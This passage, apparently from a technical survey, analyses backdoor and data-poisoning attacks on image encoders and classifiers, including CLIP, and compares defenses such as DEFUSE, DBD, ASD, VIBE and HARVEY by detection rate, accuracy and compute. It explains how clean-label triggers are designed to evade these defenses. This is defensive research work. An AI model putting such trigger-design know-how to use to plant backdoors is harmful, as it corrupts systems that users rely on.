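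In tests on ImageNet, *DEFUSE* caught 93.4% of BadEncoder's triggered pictures, and 84.3% of the pictures it flagged really had a trigger. For DRUPE, the figures were 80.2% and 84.7%. The weakest detectors in the comparison had a precision near 50%, which suggests that half of the test pictures were triggered. If so, *DEFUSE* also flagged about 17% of the clean pictures in the BadEncoder test. At those rates, if one picture in a hundred had a trigger, a user who checked 10,000 pictures would catch 93 of the 100 triggered ones and flag about 1,700 clean ones. The paper's own test with 1% triggered data also suggests that the method is less reliable when triggers are rare. When each defense could remove at most 10% of the data, *DEFUSE* remained effective against a backdoored CLIP model but not in general.

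The method can also replace a suspicious picture with a regenerated one. This cut the success rate of one attack on CLIP from 95.2% to 8.0% and of another from 88.9% to 0%, but CLIP then classified only 22.0% and 28.4% of the triggered pictures correctly. An attacker who can compute gradients through the whole defense can add noise that raises the similarity score. This lowered the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered picture looks more suspicious than a random clean one, to 0.78. Adding random noise to these pictures before the check raised it to 0.90.

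### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect encoder with two trusted ones, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, without using a generated picture. It relies on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to agree about which pictures are similar. The defender trains a 12-layer network on clean pictures to score how well the suspect encoder's feature vector matches the trusted encoders' vectors for the same picture. Matching vectors get a low score, called energy, and vectors from different pictures get a high one. If the suspect encoder represents a truck as a banana, the score should be high, because the trusted encoders still represent it as a truck.

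They prove that, for an ideal score E,

(average E for mismatched vectors) − (average E for matched vectors) ≥ I(S; R),

where I(S; R) is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's features S and the trusted encoders' features R, meaning how much one reveals about the other. The gap is therefore positive whenever the encoders share information. But "mismatched" in the proof means that the suspect's vector comes from a random other picture. A backdoored encoder sends every triggered picture to the same target class, and an attacker can choose where exactly, so the theorem makes detection plausible without guaranteeing it.

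A second network repairs the features. It learns to recover the suspect encoder's clean vector from a noisy copy and the two trusted vectors. At test time, it moves the suspicious vector in 20 steps toward one that fits the trusted vectors. Across seven attacks on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the average attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and clean accuracy was 77.5%. The paper doesn't compare the method with *DEFUSE*, which has the same first author.

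Chen and colleagues also tested the defense with four trusted encoders, some of which the attacker had corrupted. With one corrupted, the attack failed completely unless that one was SigLIP2, in which case it succeeded 25.7% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 62.5% to 32.7%. With three corrupted, the attack succeeded 3.9% of the time if SigLIP2 was the clean one and 67.9% to 96.0% of the time otherwise. The defense therefore depends much more on SigLIP2 than on the other three encoders.

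A defender who trusts DINOv2 could also train the classifier directly on its features. In the previous section, DBD and VIBE reached clean accuracies of 81% to 83% using frozen DINOv2 features on ImageNet with poisoned labels, compared with 77.5% for the repaired encoder. The versions of DINOv2 may differ, but the comparison suggests that repairing a suspect encoder is worthwhile mainly when that encoder can do something the trusted ones can't, or when the user has already built products on it.

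Neither method replaces sorting the labels. When a clean encoder processes a poisoned dataset, an image of a truck with a small patch keeps nearly all of its truck features. The image should regenerate as a truck, and its features should match those from the trusted encoders, while the classifier learns the small shift in features that the patch causes.

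## Clean-label attacks

Sorting the labels helps only if some of them are false, and in a clean-label attack they are all correct.

If the target class is "cat" and the encoder ignores the trigger, a cat image with the trigger has features similar to those of other cat images, so its loss in DBD's second stage is no higher than theirs. If DBD removes its label anyway because the cat looks unusual, the network will probably still predict "cat" in the third stage.

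A clean-label attack also adds no pictures of trucks, ships or frogs with the trigger to the training set. In a dirty-label attack, such pictures weaken the link between the trigger and "cat" once the network predicts their true classes.

### Why the attacker has to hide the cat

Correct labels make the attacker's job harder too. In the linear model of a dirty-label attack, the false label forced the trigger to add at least 2τ to the "cat" score. For a real cat x with the trigger Δx, training only requires

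(w_cat − w_dog) · (x + Δx) ≥ τ.

If the model already recognizes x by that margin, the condition holds even when the trigger adds nothing.

The label-consistent attack, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, gets around this by perturbing each picture to mislead a network before adding the trigger. According to Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, they had found that simply adding a fixed trigger to target-class pictures doesn't work. Suppose the model prefers "dog" to "cat" by m on the perturbed cat. Fitting the label then requires

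(w_cat − w_dog) · Δx ≥ τ + m.

The better the perturbation hides the cat, the more the trigger has to contribute. The training step also gets larger, because its size is proportional to 1 − p_cat. This factor is 0.02 when the model gives the cat label 98% probability and 0.90 when it gives the label 10%, so the model learns the trigger 45 times as strongly from the hidden cat.

The inequality assumes that the trained model still mistakes the perturbed cat for a dog when the trigger is absent. The model could instead learn the perturbation as a sign of cats. The inequality also covers only "cat" against "dog", so it guarantees nothing for a triggered truck unless some perturbed cats look like trucks.

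### Other designs

Xiang and colleagues describe several other clean-label attacks, including SIG and Refool. But Gao and colleagues tested Refool with false labels, so its failure against ASD doesn't show that ASD stops clean-label attacks.

Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks keep the trigger out of the training set. The attacker starts with a cat picture c and a truck picture s, adds the trigger to the truck, and looks for a picture z that stays close to the cat in its pixels but matches the triggered truck in its features. With g as the attacker's encoder, the problem is roughly

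minimize ‖g(z) − g(T(s))‖ while z stays close to c.

A person sees a poisoned image as a cat, correctly labeled "cat", but its features resemble those of a truck carrying the attacker's trigger. A network with similar features learns to classify triggered trucks as cats, and the attacker uses the real trigger at test time. Sleeper Agent extends this approach with a gradient-based search that enforces the match in feature space.

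In Narcissus and COMBAT, the attacker uses a surrogate for the victim's model to tune the trigger, or a network that generates it. Such a trigger can itself raise the target class's score, in which case the attacker doesn't need to obscure the features that normally identify that class in the poisoned images.

### When a clean-label attack should work

Xiang and colleagues restate a theorem by Yu and colleagues that bounds the backdoored model's error on triggered pictures, counting the target class as the right answer. Besides the training loss L and a measure R of how flexible the network is, the bound depends on three properties of the trigger:

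- ε is the average probability that a model trained on clean data gives the target class when it sees triggered pictures of that class.
- λ measures how much the trigger differs between pictures of the target class and other pictures. It is 1 for one fixed pattern.
- κ measures how much the trigger's effect depends on the picture under it.

With N training pictures and a share α of the target class poisoned, the error is, with high probability, at most

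λ · O( (L + R)/α + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nα)) + ε + κ + (λ − 1)/λ ),

where δ is a small allowed chance of failure. A low ε means that the attacker has hidden the cat well, as in the label-consistent attack.

This works against an attacker who faces DBD. With the constants from the earlier example, a picture has an SCE loss of about 2.8 if its label gets a probability of 0.33, and 0.4 if its label gets 0.9. If the defender's features resemble those of a clean model, the property that tightens the attacker's bound also pushes the picture into the high-loss half. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so an attack with a high ε can still succeed.

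Xiang and colleagues apply the theorem to training sets that a defender enlarges with generated pictures. Existing clean-label triggers work much worse on such pictures, and they blame ε. They measured it on two datasets:

| Pictures and attack | ImageNet-10-S | Pets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures, existing attacks | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Generated pictures, existing attacks | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Generated pictures, InvLBA | 0.38 | 0.23 |

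The explanation is plausible for ImageNet-10-S but weak for Pets, where ε hardly changes between natural and generated pictures.

InvLBA, the paper's own attack, adds the trigger inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the picture. At an intermediate step, the attacker replaces the compressed picture z with (1 + w)z + b, tuning w and b so that a surrogate classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the target class, whatever they originally showed. This seems to work against the stated aim, since a trigger that raises the target class's score everywhere should also raise ε, although the measured ε fell. InvLBA raised attack success by 46% on average, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The paper also claims that the attack is robust against leading defenses. Its overview of defenses covers filters, input checks and repairs of finished models,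 but not methods like DBD that change training.

### DBD against the label-consistent attack

Huang and colleagues tested only one clean-label attack, the label-consistent one, but at two perturbation strengths and two poisoning rates. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent:

| Largest pixel change (of 255) | Poisoned cats | No defense | Neural Cleanse | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
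| 16 | 300 | 95.3 / 92.2 | 94.5 / 0.7 | 91.9 / 0.46 |
| 16 | 1,250 | 94.9 / 99.3 | 94.9 / 1.3 | 89.7 / 0.01 |
| 32 | 300 | 94.9 / 97.7 | 94.5 / 0.7 | 90.0 / 0.15 |
| 32 | 1,250 | 94.8 / 99.2 | 94.6 / 1.4 | 91.5 / 0.34 |

DBD stops the attack in all four cases but loses 3.4 to 5.2 points of clean accuracy, more than the two or three points it lost under the dirty-label attacks. Neural Cleanse stops the attack nearly as well and is more accurate, but it needs 2,500 clean images, and the trigger here, a 2×2 patch, is an easy one.

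Huang and colleagues attribute DBD's success against clean-label attacks to the scattering described earlier, in which the encoder gives a perturbed cat image features like those of another class. If they are right, DBD in effect handles a clean-label attack as a dirty-label one. The defender discards the label "cat", although it is correct, because it doesn't match the image's features.

The very low success rates partly support this. Of the 9,000 test pictures that are not cats, 0.01% is a single picture. A model with 89.7% clean accuracy makes about 1,000 mistakes on the test set, so it should mislabel far more than one of these pictures as "cat" even without a trigger. The trigger therefore seems to have made "cat" less likely. That would happen if the network predicted "dog" or "deer" for many of the perturbed cats and so learned to link the patch with those classes. Or the defended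 model may rarely predict "cat" at all, which would also explain the lost accuracy. Per-class accuracy would settle the question, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

### What the filtering figures show

If the perturbation scattered all the triggered cats, they would have the highest losses among the pictures labeled "cat". Huang and colleagues counted how many of the highest-loss pictures with that label were poisoned:

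| Pictures flagged | Poisoned, label-consistent | Share | Share under BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 163 | 43% | 100% |
| 750 | 278 | 37% | 98% |
| 1,500 | 517 | 34% | 91% |
| 2,250 | 732 | 33% | 70% |

About 25% of cats chosen at random would be poisoned, so the ranking does only a little better than chance. Most triggered cats have losses much like those of clean cats, so the scattering must be partial. Spectral signatures did worse than chance, as only 2% to 14% of the pictures they selected were poisoned, and activation clustering kept all 1,250 poisoned pictures.

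Yet DBD's labeled pool of 25,000 images contained only 13 poisoned ones. The two results are compatible because DBD ranks the whole training set at once, and cats are hard to classify. After the defender flags 2,250 cats, 518 poisoned ones remain among the other 2,750. A pool with equal numbers of each class would include the 2,500 cats with the lowest losses, at least 268 of them poisoned, so the real pool must have contained far fewer cats. If the poisoned share doesn't rise as the loss falls, it contained fewer than 1,000 cats.

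So DBD kept the poisoned pictures out mostly by keeping cats out. That is enough for a defender who only wants a clean pool, but it depends on the target class being hard. With an easier class, a pool like this might contain a few hundred poisoned pictures with their labels, close to the 300 that gave the attack a success rate of 92% to 98% in ordinary training.

The count also comes from the start of the third stage. As the network improves, more cat images get their labels back, and these can include triggered ones. The final success rate shows that no backdoor formed, but not how many triggered images got their labels back.

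A test with an easier target class would help. Sabolić and colleagues targeted "airplane" and listed DBD at 89.7% clean accuracy and 0.0% attack success. These figures match the original ones for "cat" after rounding, so they are probably not a new measurement.

### Other defenses against the same attack

Gao and colleagues ran the label-consistent attack on three datasets, again with class number 3 as the target and a quarter of it poisoned. The cells give clean accuracy and attack success rate, in percent:

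| Dataset | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 / 99.9 | 86.6 / 1.3 | 90.6 / 0.1 | 93.1 / 0.9 |
| GTSRB | 97.3 / 100 | 90.4 / 2.3 | 89.7 / 0.3 | 97.3 / 0 |
| ImageNet subset | 80.1 / 42.8 | 82.8 / 0.8 | 81.8 / 0 | 82.2 / 0 |

The attack was weak on the ImageNet subset even without a defense, so the last row shows little about how well the defenses work. On the other two datasets, ASD protects about as well as DBD and reduces accuracy much less. Fine-pruning failed on both, with attack success rates of 92.8% and 99.3%, although it had 5% of the clean data.

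ASD probably benefits from the same effect as DBD. Gao and colleagues write that ranking all classes together, as ASD does from epoch 61, helps keep poisoned pictures of the target class out of the labeled pool. Before that, ASD fills a quota for every class, which leaves it vulnerable, since four poisoned pictures among the 100 trusted ones were enough for the attack to succeed.

Detectors based on fast learning have a more direct reason to work, because they need only a trigger that a network learns before it learns to recognize the cats, not a false label. The evidence on them is mixed. Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.0% against their own method, V&B. Sabolić and colleagues measured 16.6% against V&B and 24.7% against CBD, which first trains a poisoned model to capture the effect of the trigger and then corrects for it. Sabolić and colleagues used a trigger that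 covers all four corners of the picture, which may explain part of the difference between the two V&B results.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* tests its method, HARVEY, against a heavier version of the attack, with half of the target class poisoned on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper reports attack success rates below 2% in the worst case. This may be easier to achieve on Tiny-ImageNet than it sounds, because a defender who correctly discards every poisoned picture has no examples of the target class left. The network then can't predict that class, with or without a trigger, and loses at most half a percentage point of clean accuracy, since the class is one of 200.

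### Removing pictures that lie far from every class

VIBE works by inferring true labels, but a clean-label attack has no false labels to correct. VIBE therefore relies on the step described earlier, which deletes the most distant group of pictures before training. Sabolić and colleagues argue that clean-label attacks need large changes to the pictures, which move them away from all the normal ones in a feature space learned without labels.

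The defender links each picture to its 50 nearest neighbors and divides the resulting network into one more group than there are classes (11 on CIFAR-10). Without a clean-label attack, the most distant group should be close enough that the defender keeps it.

They tested the step on three clean-label attacks and on BadNets. The third clean-label attack, CLBA, comes from a 2024 paper by Yu and colleagues. The figures are attack success rates, with clean accuracy in parentheses:

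| Attack | VIBE without the filter | VIBE with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 14.0% (94.6%) | 6.0% (94.3%) |
| SIG | 45.0% (94.2%) | 14.7% (92.7%) |
| CLBA | 89.3% (94.6%) | 14.1% (94.1%) |
| BadNets | 0.4% (94.5%) | 0.4% (94.4%) |

Inferring the labels does almost nothing against CLBA. The filter provides most of the protection, and it still leaves about one in seven triggered pictures misclassified. VIBE defended less well against clean-label attacks than against any dirty-label attack in the main comparison except the two by Qi and colleagues, although Sabolić and colleagues say in a footnote that clean-label attacks are much easier to defend against.

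The paper also reports that VIBE has the best average over the three clean-label attacks and that every baseline fails against at least one attack, giving CLBA as the example. The baselines include DBD and ASD, so this is the strongest sign that their good results against the label-consistent attack don't extend to clean-label attacks in general. However, ASD held SIG to 0.6% in the comparison by Chen, Wu and Zhou, which suggests that the type of attack matters as much as whether the labels are correct.

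The filter can remove only pictures that the trigger moves out of their class in feature space, so an attacker can look for a trigger that doesn't move them far.

### Frozen encoders

The label-consistent attack had almost no effect on a linear layer over a frozen DINOv2 encoder. When Sabolić and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, logistic regression on all the training labels had 99.1% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 0.2%. The attack's perturbation is usually tuned against an ordinary classifier and apparently doesn't hide the image's content from a much larger encoder, so the layer can fit the labels without the trigger.

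The label-consistent attack can fail in two ways. If the perturbation completely fools the defender's encoder, the image's label looks wrong and low-loss selection discards the label. If the perturbation doesn't fool the encoder at all, the image keeps its label, but the model learns little about the trigger from it. The attacker needs a perturbation that partly fools the encoder, and has to find it without access to that encoder.

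SIG doesn't depend on a perturbation of this kind, and frozen encoders did much worse against it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with small encoders, SIG succeeded more than half of the time on both datasets. A layer can learn the stripes from recognizable pictures if the stripes cause a large, consistent shift in the features.

### The designs missing from these tests

The label-consistent attack is the only clean-label attack in the DBD paper, the HARVEY paper and the main comparison of the ASD paper. The VIBE paper adds SIG and CLBA. None of these comparisons includes Narcissus, COMBAT, Hidden Trigger, Sleeper Agent or InvLBA. Other groups may have tested some of these defenses against those five attacks, but the defenses' own papers report no such results, so the analysis below is inferred from how the methods work.

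Discarding labels should help against Hidden Trigger if the attacker's features transfer to the defender's encoder. The encoder then places the poisoned picture near triggered trucks, which probably still resemble other trucks, so the label "cat" produces a high loss. DBD would remove the label, and the network might predict "truck", which works against the attack. If the features don't transfer, the encoder treats the picture as an ordinary cat. The picture keeps its label, but the network learns nothing about triggered trucks from it.

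The third stage makes this less certain because it trains the whole network, which changes the features. Sleeper Agent may therefore be harder to stop, if its match holds up better as a network trains. In both attacks, the training pictures contain no visible pattern that a network could learn early, so detectors that look for fast learning can work only if the hidden feature itself is easy to learn.

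### Triggers that resemble the target class

The defense is likely to do worse against triggers like those of Narcissus and InvLBA. A trigger of this kind can fool even a linear classifier trained only on clean data. Let d = μ_cat − μ_truck be the difference between the average cat and the average truck. If the classifier assigns each picture to the nearest average, it scores "truck" above "cat" by ½‖d‖² on an average truck. Adding a trigger s·d reduces that lead by s‖d‖², so any s above one half makes the classifier label the truck a cat. The classifier can't ignore d without losing its ability to tell cats from trucks.

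In this linear case, the trigger is half the difference between a truck and a cat, which is easily visible. Deep networks can respond strongly to much fainter patterns, so an attacker can look for one that raises the "cat" score without looking like a cat. Adding this pattern to real cat images in the training set strengthens a response that the network would partly have anyway.

Low-loss selection would favor a cat picture with extra evidence for "cat". Its loss is lower than that of a plain cat picture, so it keeps its label. If the defender removes the label, the network predicts "cat" with high confidence and trains on that prediction. ASD later tests for a large fall in loss, but the loss here is already low. VIBE would correctly infer "cat", and its outlier filter would probably treat the picture as a typical member of the class.

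A detector that looks for examples the model learns quickly might still flag these pictures, because they share an easily learned pattern. Deleting them would remove the part of the attack's effect that comes from poisoning, but not the part that also occurs in a clean model, which can be large. BLTO's triggers, for example, usually fooled clean encoders on CIFAR-10.

The main evidence on the other side is an adaptive attack on VIBE, in which Sabolić and colleagues tuned a trigger to move pictures toward the target class in feature space. It succeeded less than 1% of the time. But this attack put the trigger on pictures of other classes and gave them false labels. VIBE restored the true labels, so the network trained on, for example, pictures of trucks that contained the trigger and were labeled "truck", and it learned to ignore the trigger. A clean-label attacker doesn't supply such pictures,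 so to get the same benefit the defender would have to make them, which requires knowing the trigger.

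## What the defenses cost in compute and accuracy

A defender usually doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned, so they run the defense every time they train. Label-free pretraining takes a lot of compute, and dropping half of the labels can lower clean accuracy even when every label was right.

### Where the time goes in DBD

Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR costs about four times as much as ordinary supervised training, the second stage 60% as much, and MixMatch twice as much. They don't say whether they mean one epoch or a whole run. The second stage lasts only ten epochs and never updates the encoder, so the 60% only makes sense per epoch. On that reading, their CIFAR-10 schedule costs

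100 × 4 + 10 × 0.6 + 190 × 2 = 786

epochs' worth of supervised training, or about four times an ordinary 200-epoch run. With 1,000 epochs of SimCLR, the usual length, the total would be 4,386, or 22 times an ordinary run.

SimCLR takes more compute per epoch than supervised training because it processes two views of every picture, and cropping, recoloring and blurring them also takes time. With two copies of each unlabeled picture, MixMatch makes 128 forward passes per step to guess labels for 64 pictures, then trains on 192 blended pictures. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, a MixMatch step takes 3.7 times as much as a supervised step on 64 pictures.

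Gao and colleagues timed the stages, in seconds:

| Dataset | ABL | DBD: SimCLR | DBD: last layer | DBD: fine-tuning | DBD: total | ASD | DBD ÷ ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 30,000 | 80 | 15,770 | 45,850 | 9,990 | 4.6 |
| GTSRB | 2,275 | 23,000 | 57 | 15,580 | 38,637 | 8,210 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet subset | 3,855 | 180,000 | 350 | 42,750 | 223,100 | 27,030 | 8.3 |

DBD takes almost 13 hours on CIFAR-10 and 62 hours on the ImageNet subset. SimCLR accounts for 65% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 81% on the ImageNet subset.

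DBD's reported training time on the ImageNet subset is probably too high. On CIFAR-10, its fine-tuning time is exactly 190 epochs of 83 seconds, and ASD's first two stages also take 83 seconds per epoch. On the ImageNet subset, its fine-tuning time of 42,750 seconds equals 190 epochs of 225 seconds, but the paper's settings call for 90 epochs. With 90 epochs, DBD would take about 200,600 seconds, still more than seven times as long as ASD.

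The reported time for ASD may be slightly too low. In its last stage, the defender trains a copy of the network on the whole dataset in every epoch, yet these epochs are only one second longer than earlier ones. DBD needs eight seconds per epoch just to fit its last layer. Correcting ASD's time would add only a few hundred seconds in total.

The length of pretraining matters much more. It was 1,000 epochs here, against 100 for Huang and colleagues. At the speeds in the table, the shorter schedule would take about 18,850 seconds on CIFAR-10, 1.9 times as long as ASD. On the ImageNet subset, with 80 epochs of fine-tuning, it would take about 36,350 seconds, 1.3 times as long. So most of ASD's speed advantage comes from the longer pretraining, which did not improve clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaged over BadNets, Blended and WaNet, clean accuracy was 91.9% with 100 epochs and 91.8% with 1,000.

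### Why the papers' totals differ

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* gives these times in hours:

| Dataset | Plain training | ABL | CBD | HARVEY | D-ST | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 19.25 |
| GTSRB | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.43 | 16.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.19 | 3.48 | 3.60 | 5.68 | 10.59 | 114.13 |

DBD takes 36 to 39 times as long as plain training in these experiments, and almost five days on Tiny-ImageNet. HARVEY takes about 1.8 times as long as plain training.

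DBD's 19.25 hours on CIFAR-10 is one and a half times what Gao and colleagues measured, although both groups pretrained for 1,000 epochs. The slower result comes from an RTX 3090, which is newer and faster than the RTX 2080 Ti that Gao and colleagues used. ABL did run faster on the newer card, in about 2,000 seconds instead of 3,200. DBD's extra time most likely comes from the software, because SimCLR's image alterations often run on the CPU, where a faster graphics card doesn't help. But the paper gives only totals, so the extra time could also come from the fine-tuning.

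How much slower a defense is than plain training also depends on the length of the plain run. Gao and colleagues don't time a plain run, but ABL's ordinary training takes 35 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, so 200 epochs would take 7,000 seconds and DBD would take 6.5 times as long. The 0.52-hour plain run behind DBD's ratio of 37 may have lasted only 100 epochs, like HARVEY's final training. Doubling it would cut the ratio to about 19, near the 22 that follows from Huang and colleagues' estimates.

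HARVEY needs little compute because it trains mostly on small subsets. If a round on CIFAR-10 flags 8,000 pictures, the next round trains on the most suspicious 4,000 for ten epochs, which is less work than one pass through the full dataset, then makes one unlearning pass over the 42,000 unflagged ones. Each of the 20 rounds therefore takes less compute than two ordinary epochs. HARVEY then trains the final network with ordinary supervised learning. Using MixMatch instead made this step six times as slow, for the small gain in protection described earlier.

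The HARVEY paper's text describes the method as slightly faster than ABL and CBD, but its table shows HARVEY taking 1.6 to 1.7 times as long on CIFAR-10. The text would be right if the times included the search for good settings. The researchers tried six settings for ABL and three for CBD and kept the best, so the full searches would take about 3.4 and 1.8 hours. Similarly, six ABL runs at the speed Gao and colleagues reported would take 19,200 seconds, almost twice as long as ASD.

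### Clean accuracy on different datasets

These are Gao and colleagues' averages over six attacks:

| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures per class | No defense | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 94.2% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| GTSRB | 43 | about 910 on average, very unequal | 97.4% | 90.8% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet subset | 30 | about 1,300 | 80.0% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| VGGFace2 | 30 | 300 | 91.4% | 90.6% | 91.4% |

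DBD loses 2.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 on GTSRB, but gains two on the ImageNet subset. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports similar losses with the same kind of network, about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on GTSRB, so the losses aren't specific to one group's code. The number of pictures per class doesn't explain the pattern either, since DBD loses less than a point on the face dataset, which has the fewest.

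Unequal class sizes probably explain part of DBD's accuracy drop on GTSRB. Suppose one sign has 2,000 training pictures and a similar one has 200. If a blurry picture of the rarer sign fits both equally well, a classifier layer trained on these pictures gives the common sign ten times the probability, 0.91 against 0.09. The correct label then has a high loss, so DBD removes that label. MixMatch's sharpening raises the common sign's probability to 0.99, and the network trains on that guess. ASD starts with equal numbers from each class and loses only 0.4 points of accuracy on GTSRB.

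Overall accuracy can hide a network's failure on a single class. If one traffic sign appears in 60 of the 12,630 test pictures, a network that never recognizes it loses only about half a percentage point of accuracy.

SimCLR's alterations may also hurt accuracy on traffic signs. SimCLR trains the encoder to give a picture and its mirror image similar features, but a mirrored "keep left" sign looks like "keep right". Color distortion can similarly make a red-bordered speed limit sign look like the gray sign that ends the limit. These alterations do little harm on photographs of trucks and cats. Huang and colleagues used the same SimCLR settings on all their datasets, and Gao and colleagues mostly followed them. A defender could turn off flips and recoloring for traffic signs, at the risk of letting more triggers survive the pretraining, but neither group tested this.

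The gain on the ImageNet subset reflects the undefended network's short training more than the merits of the defense. The undefended network trained from scratch for 90 epochs on fewer than 39,000 pictures, or about 3.5 million picture views, while the defended network saw about 78 million views during SimCLR alone. With only 100 epochs of pretraining on their own subset, Huang and colleagues measured an average gain of half a point across three attacks. The test set is also so small that chance alone moves a single accuracy figure by about a point either way.

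### Many classes and small networks

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* reports an average accuracy of 57.0% without a defense and 51.3% with DBD. Some of this loss comes from the failed selection described earlier. Under the dirty-label attacks, it left only about 40,000 correct labels in the labeled pool, or 200 per class, compared with 450 per class for the undefended network.

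DBD lost 6.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 in tests by Sabolić and colleagues, where it stopped three of the four attacks. With many similar classes, a linear layer on SimCLR features makes more mistakes, so the low-loss half of the data, whose labels DBD keeps, contains fewer of the images that would teach the network to tell those classes apart. HARVEY, which keeps the labels of everything it doesn't flag, matched the undefended network's 57.1% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet.

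DBD is especially costly with a small network. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* gives these averages for WRN-16-1:

| Dataset | No defense | DBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| GTSRB | 96.7% | 72.9% | 96.8% |

The network is large enough for the classes, as the first column shows. SimCLR's task of telling individual pictures apart asks for much more.

Methods that unlearn pictures can lose accuracy if they also unlearn clean ones. On CIFAR-10, ABL's clean accuracy fell to 84.1% under WaNet and 82.7% under Refool. Gao and colleagues attribute this to clean pictures among those ABL isolated and unlearned.

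### When nobody has poisoned the data

On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ASD reached 93.8% clean accuracy. Undefended networks in the same paper scored 93.6% to 94.9% on poisoned copies of the dataset, so ASD probably lowers accuracy by a point or less. It also scored 93.8% at a 1% poisoning rate under all three attacks tested, so its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on having much poison to remove.

Huang and colleagues' tables contain no run of DBD on unpoisoned data. The closest case is the label-consistent attack with 300 poisoned cat images, which leaves 99.4% of the training set untouched. DBD lost three to five points of clean accuracy there. Most of that loss would presumably remain without the poisoned images, because DBD always discards half of the labels. A company that used DBD on a hundred datasets, one of them poisoned, would therefore lose about three to five points on every model to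 stop one backdoor.

### Reusing a pretrained encoder

SimCLR doesn't use labels, so a defender who needs several classifiers for the same images has to run it only once. With five classifiers on CIFAR-10, its 30,000 seconds of training would average 6,000 per classifier.

A defender can also skip this stage by downloading an encoder. At Gao and colleagues' speeds, DBD would then take about 15,850 seconds on CIFAR-10, a third of the original time. On the ImageNet subset, with 90 epochs of fine-tuning, it would take 20,600 seconds instead of 200,600. If the defender also keeps the encoder frozen, each picture's features can be computed once and stored, and only the last layer needs training, which took 80 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 350 on the subset.

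The effect on accuracy depends on the encoder. The frozen DINOv2 encoder in the clean-label tests was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than an undefended ResNet-18. But it is a much larger network, so it needs more compute to classify each image, which offsets some of the savings in training. Sabolić and colleagues suggest replacing their own pretraining with DINOv2 or CLIP, provided the encoder comes from a trusted supplier or a pretraining method designed to resist backdoors.

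They also found that VIBE converges faster after pretraining on the poisoned pictures, so part of the time spent on pretraining comes back later.

### The price of trusted pictures

ASD saves computing time partly by using trusted pictures, which someone has to find and check. It needs ten per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10, 430 for GTSRB and 2,000 for a 200-class dataset such as Tiny-ImageNet. If each picture takes a minute, the 430 traffic signs take about seven hours, three times as long as ASD's training on that dataset. Fine-pruning and NAD use 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, which would take about 42 hours at the same rate.

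Using fewer trusted pictures can reduce accuracy as well as protection. On CIFAR-10, ASD's clean accuracy with one trusted picture per class was 80.6% under BadNets and 85.9% under WaNet, compared with about 93% with ten.

The ASD variant that takes its 100 trusted pictures from ImageNet avoids this work on the new dataset, but its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower on average across four attacks. The ten extra epochs of MixMatch and the single epoch on the last layer add about 14 minutes to ASD's 2.8 hours.
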